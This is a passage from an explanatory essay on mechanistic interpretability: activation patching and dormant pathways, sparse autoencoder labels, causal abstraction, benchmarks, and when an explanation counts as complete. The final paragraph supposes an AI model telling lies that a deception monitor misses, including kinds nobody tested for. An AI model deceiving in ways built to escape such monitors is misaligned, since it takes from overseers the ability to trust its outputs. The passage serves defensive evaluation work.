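An intervention can also make a component seem more important than it is. When researchers suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird soon recovers its song. The sudden silence disrupts the circuits that depend on the region's signals, so the immediate effect doesn't reliably show what the region itself does. Setting a neuron to zero could cause a similar disruption in a network if the neuron's activity is rarely near zero in normal use. Researchers can reduce this risk by replacing the neuron's activity with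 its value on another real input.

### Dormant pathways

In activation patching, researchers replace part of a model's activity in one run with activity saved from another. For example, they run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save the activity of one component, and copy it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. Researchers can also copy only the activity along a single direction and leave everything perpendicular to it unchanged.

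Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that patching a direction can have exactly the expected effect even when the network doesn't normally use that direction. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that returns whatever number x it receives. It sets the units to x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

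The table shows what happens when the input is 3 and a researcher copies activity from a run on 5.

| What the researcher copies | Hidden units after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, 0, 3 | 3 |
| Unit 1 | 5, 0, 3 | 3 |
| Unit 2 | 3, 0, 3 | 3 |
| Units 1 and 2 | 5, 0, 3 | 3 |
| Unit 3 | 3, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction midway between units 1 and 2 | 4, 1, 3 | 5 |

The direction in the last row combines two units. The first differs between the two runs but can't affect the output, and the second can affect the output but is otherwise always zero. Patching the direction moves the second unit away from zero, and the output becomes 5. Someone who looked only at outputs would think this direction carried the number just as unit 3 does.

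Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that, in a network this simple, one could rotate the axes so that the misleading direction became the one that carries the number. They argue that the distinction is less arbitrary in a real language model, where such a rotation would have to mix the activity of separate components.

They found a real case in GPT-2. When a sentence mentions Mary and John together and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model gives "Mary" odds of about 33 to 1 over "John" on average. The team copied activity between sentences that differed only in which name came first, and measured how much this reduced the logarithm of the odds. They chose a group of neurons that, according to earlier research, contributed little to the task. Copying the activity of the whole group raised the logarithm by 8%. But copying a single direction within the group, which they had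 trained to have an effect, lowered it by 46.7%, which would cut odds of 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

The team then split the direction into a part that can't reach the output and a part that can. Patching the disconnected part alone did nothing, and patching the connected part alone reduced the preference by only 13.5%, so most of the original effect needed both. By contrast, patching a direction in the main stream of activity, which every layer reads from and adds to, reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after the team removed that direction's disconnected part. Patching can therefore find directions that the network uses, provided that researchers check for dormant pathways.

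Others have disputed the word "illusion", because a dormant pathway is still part of the network's causal structure. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, leave that question open and measure how much of an effect the network produces by itself. They compare the effect of copying each direction with the effect of copying the whole state that contains it. In the table, copying units 1 and 2 together leaves the output unchanged, because the direction in the last row adds 2 and the perpendicular direction, unit 1 minus unit 2, subtracts 2. Copying only the perpendicular direction would make the hidden units 4, −1 and 3 and the output 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that effects add up, at least approximately, whenever one splits a state into perpendicular parts. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has an opposing effect.

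Training a direction to have the largest possible effect favours such parts. Tanyel and Ayvaz gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, pairs of film reviews with opposite verdicts. Patching one trained direction just before the output moved the model's answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across 14 models.

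SAE latents should be less prone to this problem, because SAE training doesn't select them for their effect on the output. But a researcher who tries hundreds of latents and reports the one that steers best is selecting for that effect.

### The coffee latents in Llama 3.1

Much of the evidence for SAE labels comes from demonstrations in which researchers turn a latent up and the model starts writing about whatever the label names. Ronge and colleagues tested how well such demonstrations generalise. They couldn't use Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the subject of the best-known examples, so they used Llama 3.1 8B and a public collection of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had labelled the latents, of which each SAE has about 32,000.

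The basic results held up. A latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and it was more active on test sentences that were closer to the subject. This latent changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. The team also turned it down and asked the model to name a part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil. The model wrote "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee".

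Some of the more abstract labels also passed. Turning up a latent for regret and sadness made the model end cheerful sentences gloomily, and turning up one for lists made it describe photosynthesis in a list.

The latent that is active on "coffin" is a different one, in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee". Similarly, a latent labelled as being about Morocco was active on "morsel" and "morals". When the team turned down the latent whose label mentions exposure to hazards, the model avoided the word "exposure" in a sentence about camera settings. In all three cases, the latent's effects fit what activates it, and only the label does not fit. Each latent would arguably meet Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a string of letters or a word.

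Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between latents. More than 150 latents across the 32 layers had labels that mentioned coffee. Three had the same label, "references to coffee", but differed in what activated them and in their effects. The team wrote ten words or phrases to suit the label of each of the five coffee latents in layer 18, but the latents generally weren't most active on the phrases written for them.

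One of the five latents, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", depended heavily on context. It was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison". Another latent, in layer 17, fit its label about the origins of coffee much better. It was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". Elsewhere, a latent labelled as about climate change was active on over 96% of all tokens.

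Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and to have little effect in late ones. The right strength varied between latents. A latent for the effects of coffee on health changed the model's stated favourite drink to coffee at a strength of 5, but at 6 and 8 the model named tea before coffee, and at 8 its grammar began to fail. Some other coffee latents had no visible effect below 10. Steering could also produce an output that was close to the label's subject but didn't match it. Turning up a latent labelled "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, rather than a pigeon, at three different strengths.

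Ronge and colleagues chose their examples rather than sampling latents at random, so the study can't give a failure rate. They also generated text with some randomness but used the same random seed throughout. A slight push can switch a model from one likely answer to another, which might be all that happened when the tennis latent changed baseball to soccer. Repeating each prompt with many seeds, or measuring the probability of "tennis" directly at each strength, would show whether the latent was having the expected effect all along. The study's main conclusion, that nobody could have told from the labels which latents would behave as expected, doesn't depend on the tennis case.

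### Labels based on a unit's effects

Ronge and colleagues recommend paying less attention to what activates a latent and more to what happens when someone manipulates it. They compare this to approving a drug, which requires good evidence about how patients respond but not a full account of the drug's chemistry.

In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, labelling a latent by its effects is fairly easy. Multiplying its direction by the weights that lead to the output shows how much the latent raises or lowers the model's score for each token in the vocabulary. The Arabic latent gives the largest increases to Arabic characters and pieces of them, and the DNA latent to combinations such as "AGT" and "GCC". In a deeper network, a latent's effect may pass through many more layers, so researchers often have to steer or ablate the latent and describe the change.

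Bricken and colleagues also tested how well labels based on inputs predict effects. They gave the language model Claude a latent's label and a token, and asked whether the latent should make that token more likely. The latent strongly promotes half of the tokens they used, and the rest were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The labels therefore contain some information about effects, but omit a good deal.

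A unit's activity is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Ronge and colleagues point to a footnote in Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet. There, the effect of ablating a latent correlated much more closely with an estimate based on the latent's influence on the output than with how active the latent was.

A label based on a latent's inputs and a label based on its effects may both be right even when they disagree. For the latent that responds to the first half of split Hebrew characters, the label based on inputs would mention first halves and the label based on effects would mention second halves. Such differences are to be expected in a model trained to predict what comes next.

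In other cases the disagreement suggests a further test. The pigeon latent's effect suggests that it may be a latent for birds in general, which researchers could check by measuring its activity on sentences about robins. If a latent has no effect at any strength, the network may not use the information, but researchers should first check whether other components are compensating or the SAE is in an unsuitable layer. A label may also name the right subject but not the direction of the effect. Anthropic's researchers found that latents with labels about discrimination could affect discrimination in the output, but not in a predictable direction.

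The choice also depends on the purpose. Someone monitoring a model for harmful requests needs to know what activates a latent, while someone trying to change the model's behaviour needs to know the latent's effects.

### Swapping one step of an algorithm

A label for a single unit can't describe a role that involves several steps. To describe such a role, many researchers use causal abstraction. They propose an algorithm, match its steps to parts of the network, and check whether intervening on a step in the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network.

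*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within each pair is the same. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results.

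Here is a simplified version of their example network. Each object x₁ to x₄ is either 0 or 1, and four hidden units compute the following, with negative results set to zero:

u₁ = x₁ − x₂, u₂ = x₂ − x₁, u₃ = x₃ − x₄, u₄ = x₄ − x₃

output = |(u₁ + u₂) − (u₃ + u₄)|

An output of 0 means "yes" and 1 means "no". The hypothesis is that u₁ and u₂ together store whether the first pair matches. To test it, a researcher runs the network on input A, copies in the values of u₁ and u₂ from input B, and compares the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

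| | Objects | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Algorithm's answer | u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1, 1, 0, 1 | yes | no | no | 0, 0, 0, 1 | no |
| Input B | 0, 1, 1, 1 | no | yes | no | 0, 1, 0, 0 | no |
| A, with u₁ and u₂ from B | | no | no | yes | 0, 1, 0, 1 | yes |
| A, with only u₁ from B | | no | no | yes | 0, 0, 0, 1 | no |

Swapping both units gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Neither input produces "yes" without the swap, so the swap can't simply have copied B's final answer. Swapping only u₁ fails, so u₁ alone doesn't store the result of the first comparison. That swap would have passed if B had begun with 1, 0 instead of 0, 1, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. They usually score it by the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

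Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained for this task found no set of neurons that matched the algorithm's steps, but they found a match after rotating the axes of the activation space.

Causal abstraction also gives a way to talk about errors, which matter to theories that tie a state's content to its function. Suppose a trained network does the task well, except that one mismatched pair puts it in the state it normally enters for matching pairs, and it gives the wrong answer. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresented the pair, but an algorithm with that exception built in would describe the network perfectly, and under that description there would be no error. Geiger and colleagues conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we are willing to prefer some algorithms over others that fit better. One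 possible reason to prefer a simpler algorithm is that it may better predict what the network does in new cases.

### Mappings that can fit anything

The rotation raises the question of what other transformations researchers may apply to a network's activity before they look for a match. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches, and then the final answer, without separately computing whether the second pair matches. A mapping can still recover the missing step, because the second pair matches exactly when the circuit's two results agree. With that mapping, the circuit counts as carrying out the three-step algorithm, even though one of the steps is computed only in the mapping.

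Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof needs a few assumptions that are plausible for language models, mainly that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, that for any output, some activity in each layer would produce it, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps. Roughly, because the activity identifies the input, a complicated enough mapping can compute what the algorithm would output after any swap and set the network's activity to produce that output.

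Such a mapping might exist in theory but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, they matched the algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights. They also matched it to trained models too small to perform the task. Neither kind of model can have been using the algorithm, so the match must have come from the mapping.

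The mappings did not always succeed. On the task with two pairs of objects, the mapping to an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their mapping wasn't flexible enough. They also point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a mapping will work on inputs outside the data used to find it.

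Most researchers already restrict the mappings, usually to rotations and other linear mappings, for which the theorem doesn't hold. The experiments support this choice. In a model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible mapping fitted almost perfectly before training and at every stage of it. The fit of linear mappings improved roughly in step with the model's performance, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

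This reply assumes that the network stores the steps linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store a sequence by using the direction of their activity for each symbol and its size for the symbol's position. A linear mapping would miss that arrangement. As of 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had shown that a step of an algorithm was stored nonlinearly, so the assumption is reasonable for now. Requiring a linear mapping doesn't protect against dormant pathways, though, because the misleading direction in the three-unit network is linear. A convincing match therefore needs a simple mapping, success on new inputs, and a comparison with a network that can't be using the algorithm.

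### Networks with random weights

Comparing a trained network with a randomised one is also useful for labels. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the team couldn't find sensible labels for them. They concluded that training gives a network's activity a richer structure than the text alone would.

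Later results were less reassuring. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model labelled a sample of the latents, then used each label to judge whether highlighted tokens in new text activated the latent. In the smallest models, the scores were lower with random weights, but the gap narrowed as model size increased, and the results overlapped for the largest model.

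These findings can be reconciled, because a network with random weights still receives the same list of numbers each time it reads "span" and passes a scrambled but consistent version of that list from layer to layer. An SAE can find that version, and "the word 'span'" is then an accurate label for it. When Heap and colleagues gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance. The automatic test correctly gives accurate labels high scores, but it doesn't measure whether they describe anything the network has learned.

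Tests that use known concepts usually distinguish trained models from random ones better than automatic label scores do. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Pythia 1B before the model's own training, when its weights were random, and after it. The trained model had only slightly higher automatic label scores but did clearly better on most tests that used known concepts. The random model scored higher on one of those tests. A simple classifier reading the concepts directly from the model's activity was right 94% of the time with the trained model and 84% with the random one, so most of the information was present in a network that had never learned to use it.

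Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks that the label scores missed, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in the trained ones. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers deal with more abstract properties. In the random models, latents in late layers were still mostly tied to one token or a few.

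## When an explanation counts as complete

Suppose the label "Arabic script" predicts when its latent is active, and the network uses that latent to predict Arabic text. The label is complete if a reader needs nothing else to predict the latent's activity and effects. The set of features could still be incomplete, because the SAE's latents might miss half of what the layer computes. Even with a full set of features and perfect labels, explaining how the network gets from one layer's features to the next would require a complete account of the computation.

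### Right on every input, without the mechanism

One small network has to add two numbers from 0 to 58, a and b, on a clock with 59 hours. Early analyses of such networks found that they place each number on a handful of circles, with a at the angle wa, where w is a different whole multiple of 2π/59 for each circle. The score for each possible answer c is then roughly a sum of terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), which are all largest when c is correct.

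A layer of neurons sits between the circles and the scores. The researchers who first analysed such a network, in 2023, described this layer as multiplying, because multiplication can combine the two angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

They ran the layer on all 3,481 possible pairs of the 59 numbers and found that this description fitted its output well. The test didn't explain the mechanism, though, because the neurons can't multiply. Each one computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero.

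One of the researchers later guessed that the layer computed xy by approximating squares, since xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. For 3 and 5, this gives 16 − 1 = 15. The guess was plausible because neurons of this type can approximate the curve of the squaring function with short straight pieces.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a different mechanism in a close variant of the network. Here the layer receives the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint lies on a line at the angle w(a + b)/2, so the layer has to double that angle. Each neuron has an angle of its own, φ. Its activity follows the cosine of w(a + b)/2 + φ, with negative values set to zero, and its effect on the score for c follows the cosine of wc + 2φ. The neurons' angles lie at fairly even intervals around the circle. Adding up their effects therefore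 approximates an integral, just as adding up thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve:

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

Yip and colleagues judge an explanation by how much work it takes to check. Running the layer on every input requires no understanding of it, so they call that check a "null interpretation". By treating the layer as an approximation of an integral, they could use its weights alone to prove an upper limit on its error for all inputs. The limits they proved were 48–70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were 3–5%. They attribute the gap to what they still don't understand about the approximation, such as how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

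The account was also incomplete. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is near the centre and the layer receives very little signal, so the scores should be weak. But a formula that included this weakness explained 86% of the variance in the scores, while one without it explained 98%. The neurons turned out to have a small second component, at twice the main value of w, which supports the right answer where the main component fails. This second component makes the network more robust, but a researcher could have dismissed it as noise because the main component accounted for more than 96% of the variance in the input to most neurons.

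The account also doesn't fit every network trained on this task equally well. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different seeds. In 100, every neuron had the same main value of w at its input and output, as the account requires. Another 27 each had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons.

### Loss recovered

Nobody can run a language model on every possible input, so researchers estimate what share of a layer's work their features account for. The usual measure is loss recovered. It compares the model's normal loss, L, with its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's activity, L_SAE, and its loss when the layer's activity is set to zero, L₀:

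loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

Suppose the normal loss is 3.0, zeroing the layer raises it to 3.5, and replacing the layer with the reconstruction raises it to 3.1. Loss recovered is then 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%. In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with 4,096 latents and 94.5% with 131,072.

The 94.5% score counts all latents, including those that nobody can interpret, and an SAE that memorised its data would get 100%, so the score doesn't show that Bricken and colleagues understood 94.5% of the layer. They also expect a long tail of rare features, so that each further percentage point takes more latents than the last. A missing rare feature that raises the loss by 2 on one token in a million raises the average by only 0.000002. They still think the 79% measures something real, because ablating and steering individual latents has sensible effects.

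The percentage also depends on how much zeroing the layer raises the loss. If zeroing had raised the loss to 8 in the example, the same SAE would have scored 98%. An SAE can look worse when the comparison is with weaker models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, put an SAE's reconstruction into the small model Pythia 160M and found that the model then predicted text about as well as a version trained on only 10% of the data.

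### Looking for known items

A more direct check is to list things a model knows and look for a latent for each. Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. For each item, they gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents most active on the last token, and had the model write labels for them. A person then judged whether any of the labels was specific to the item.

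Whether an item had a latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the text. The team tested 100–200 items in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The chance of finding a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents out of 34 million, so its threshold was a little under one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE would need around a billion live latents to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

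Information can be present even when no single latent represents it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The check therefore shows that a list of features is incomplete. The stitching experiments, which added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones, showed that the reconstruction is incomplete too. The check also depends on automatic labels, so a borough would count as missing if its latent had a poor label, and it covers only the items that a researcher thinks to look for.

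### The unexplained remainder

Whatever an SAE misses in a layer's activity, x, is left in the remainder, x − x̂, which some researchers call dark matter. If it consists of rare features, larger SAEs should eventually find them. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear formula to predict the remainders of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 from x. On average they could predict about half of the remainder, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs. They could also predict most of the variation in its size. The remainder is therefore more than random noise, and the SAEs seem to be failing to learn some large regions of activation space.

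As the SAEs grew at fixed sparsity, the predictable part of the remainder shrank, which is consistent with it containing features that larger SAEs learn. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size in the middle layers and fell only slightly in some others. If that trend continues, adding latents will never produce a complete set.

Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on the two parts separately. The one trained on the unpredictable part did modestly worse: it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other SAE, and its labels scored about five percentage points lower. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions about as much as that part's size would suggest, so the model does use the unpredictable part.

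This doesn't prove that the network stores features nonlinearly, because an SAE's encoder is nonlinear and its mistakes could be hard to predict with a linear formula. When Engels and colleagues used a more powerful method to choose the latents' activities, the total error fell by 3–5%, but the unpredictable part hardly changed. Poor encoding is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the unpredictable part, although the SAE's directions could still be.

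Large and small SAEs also did worst on mostly the same tokens, so a researcher can check whether the inputs that matter for a project are among those that SAEs consistently reconstruct badly.

### Rebuilding the activity from words

Loss recovered tests the latents but not their labels. Bricken and colleagues suggested testing both by replacing the latents' real activity with activity predicted from the labels, then running the model. They estimated this would cost $12,500–25,000 for one passage of 4,096 tokens with 100,000 latents.

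Paulo and Belrose tried it on a smaller scale. They replaced part of one layer of Pythia 160M with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to produce a layer's output from its input. Their transcoder had 32,768 latents, with 32 active at a time. They gave Llama 3 8B each latent's label and a passage, and had it rate from 0 to 10 how active the latent should be on the last token. Over 10,000 passages, this took about 327 million ratings.

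Using the ratings directly made the model almost as bad as an untrained one. Labels that are only slightly too broad cause this problem when there are many of them. If the ratings were right about 99% of inactive latents, they would still wrongly switch on about 330, ten times the number that should be active. The real figure was around 80%, so the ratings wrongly switched on more than 6,500 latents per token. Paulo and Belrose then adjusted the ratings so that each latent was active about as often as it should be. This removed most of the false activations but also switched off many latents that should have been active, and the model did about as badly as when they set the transcoder's output to zero.

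Llama 3 8B, which is far weaker than current models, may be part of the problem. The experiment can't show whether a detail was missing from the labels or the rater overlooked it.

A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, uses no latents. Anthropic introduced it in 2026. One copy of a model turns a layer's activity into a short English description, and another copy turns the description back into activity. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variance. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activity. A description could do that without explaining the activity, just as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing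 its plot.

Interventions provide some independent support for the descriptions. One description indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Researchers changed the word to "mouse" and steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld argue that a similar experiment shows a causal link to the output, but not whether the state is a belief, an instruction or something else.

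Some experimental evidence supports their worry that a description can allow good reconstruction without being accurate. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training for reconstruction made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour, but also added more details that the context doesn't support. An alternative method, based on the range of activities that would fit a description rather than a single one, kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

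### Standards from outside the SAE

Researchers can't tell from an SAE's reconstruction error whether it has found the right features, so some compare its features with ones they already know. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) did this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, using the sentences about Mary and John from their work on dormant pathways. The attributes that matter in these sentences are the name that should come next (Mary), the name that appears twice (John), and the order of the names. The team used sentences in which they knew all three attributes to work out directions in GPT-2 for the attributes' values. These directions form a supervised dictionary.

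They used it as a benchmark for three tests. To measure completeness, they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction alone, then on the remainder, with the reconstruction replaced by its average. If the model can still do the task from the remainder, the latents have missed something, however good the reconstruction is. To measure control, they counted how many latents they had to swap to change one attribute, regardless of how those latents were labeled. To measure interpretability, they checked how closely individual latents matched the attributes.

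The SAEs contained latents that matched the attributes, but they gave less control over the model than the supervised dictionary did. SAEs trained only on sentences of this type needed fewer changes than SAEs trained on general text. Makelov and colleagues found that if one attribute was even slightly stronger in the activity than another, the SAE tended to learn only the stronger one. They also found that the SAE often split a two-valued attribute into many latents with no clear meaning.

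A supervised dictionary contains only the attributes that people thought of, so an SAE with different but equally good features could do badly in the comparison. Artificial data avoid this problem because the researcher chooses all the features. The SynthSAEBench benchmark has 16,384 features, each with a random direction. About two thirds are arranged in trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. The rest occur independently. Some features are far more common than others.

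In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used these data to audit SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and built a perfect one by hand, giving it 4,096 of the true features and their exact activities. A good score should rank the perfect SAE first. Chanin also repeated the tests on one SAE with different seeds and checked whether other SAEs' scores improved during training.

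| Score | What it measures | What Chanin found |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 113 datasets | Whether a few latents are enough to recognise a known concept | Most reliable score; varied by about 0.2% between repeats |
| Sparse probing with 5 datasets | The same | Tracked how well SAEs recovered the true directions, but was near its maximum for most of them |
| Automatic label score | Whether a label predicts a latent's activity | Varied by 0.5% between repeats, but didn't reliably separate similar SAEs |
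| RAVEL | Whether latents can change one attribute of something without affecting others | Overall disentanglement score was stable; the score for causing the change was noisier |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the latents for one category leaves related categories intact | Unrelated to recovery of the true directions at its usual setting; fell during training at larger settings |
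| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing the latents for a misleading cue removes a classifier's bias | Ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones |

RAVEL and the automatic label score need real text, so researchers can't use the artificial data to check whether these scores track the true features. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the last two scores in the table. Even the better scores are of limited help with small design choices. Chanin trained four versions of one SAE design with three seeds each, and on several scores a different version scored best for each seed.

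The perfect SAE in this audit is incomplete because it has 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Since the data are sums of directions, the benchmark also can't show how well an SAE would describe a network that stores some information another way.

### The shortest adequate description

If none of these measures can certify that an explanation is complete, researchers need another rule for when to stop. One candidate is to look for the shortest adequate description. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) connect understanding with compression. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions over time.

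This rule gives a sensible answer for the coloured shapes. Suppose there are ten colours and ten shapes, all equally common. Specifying one of the 100 combinations takes log₂ 100 bits, or about 6.6, and so does specifying the colour and shape separately. But the list of combinations needs 100 directions, while the list of colours and shapes needs only 20. Separate colours and shapes therefore give the shorter total description, even though an SAE's sparsity penalty favours the combinations. An SAE that memorised its data would do very badly under this rule, because its list of directions would be as long as the data.

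Shortness can't be the whole standard, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. Bricken and colleagues tried using the total information in the SAE and the data as a single number to guide their work, but it generally didn't track how interpretable the latents seemed. An SAE with hundreds of latents active at once could have a lower total than a sparser one because it reconstructed the activity more accurately. This result counts against one way of measuring length in one small model, and a measure that gave more weight to what readers find simple might do better.

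Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to follow the network's own steps. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness, over a given range of inputs, if its intermediate states also match the network's at each layer. A table of all 3,481 answers would have perfect behavioural faithfulness for the clock-arithmetic network but no explanatory faithfulness. Whether the multiplication account has explanatory faithfulness depends on how finely researchers choose to divide the computation. It gets the states before and after the layer of neurons roughly right, so it passes if only those states count, but fails if each neuron's activity counts as well.

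Some knowledge may have no short description. If a model has memorised thousands of birthdays, no formula will shorten the list, so even the shortest adequate description will contain every birthday. Whether researchers need to write them all out depends on what the description is for.

### Completeness for a stated purpose

Alternatively, researchers can call an explanation complete only for a stated purpose, range of inputs, and margin of error. If the purpose is to predict the clock-arithmetic network's answers, the table of 3,481 answers is complete and has no error. If the purpose is to put an upper limit on the layer's error without running every input, the table is useless, but the integral is enough, provided that a limit of 48–70% is acceptable. Predicting what happens when a particular neuron is missing also requires that neuron's angle and weights.

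The same goes for labels. "Arabic script" is complete for someone browsing a catalogue of latents, but not for someone building a detector.

This rule is easier to apply than the search for the shortest description because it makes "complete" a claim that a test can refute. It also defines "adequate", so length can then help researchers choose between explanations that meet the same standard. Researchers could pick a purpose that their explanation already serves, but stating the purpose, inputs and acceptable error before the test would prevent that.

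The kind of error that matters also depends on the explanation's purpose. Loss recovered is an average, so it suits someone who wants to know how a model usually works. Enumerative safety needs a limit on the worst-case error, which an average can't provide.

Showing that a failure is rare takes a lot of evidence. Suppose a monitor for deception has to miss fewer than one lie in a thousand. If the true miss rate were exactly one in a thousand, the chance of no misses in n independent tests would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches about 3,000. Researchers would therefore need about 3,000 lies, all detected, to support the claim with 95% confidence. Even then, the result would hold only for lies like those in the sample, and a model might tell a kind of lie that nobody had thought to include.
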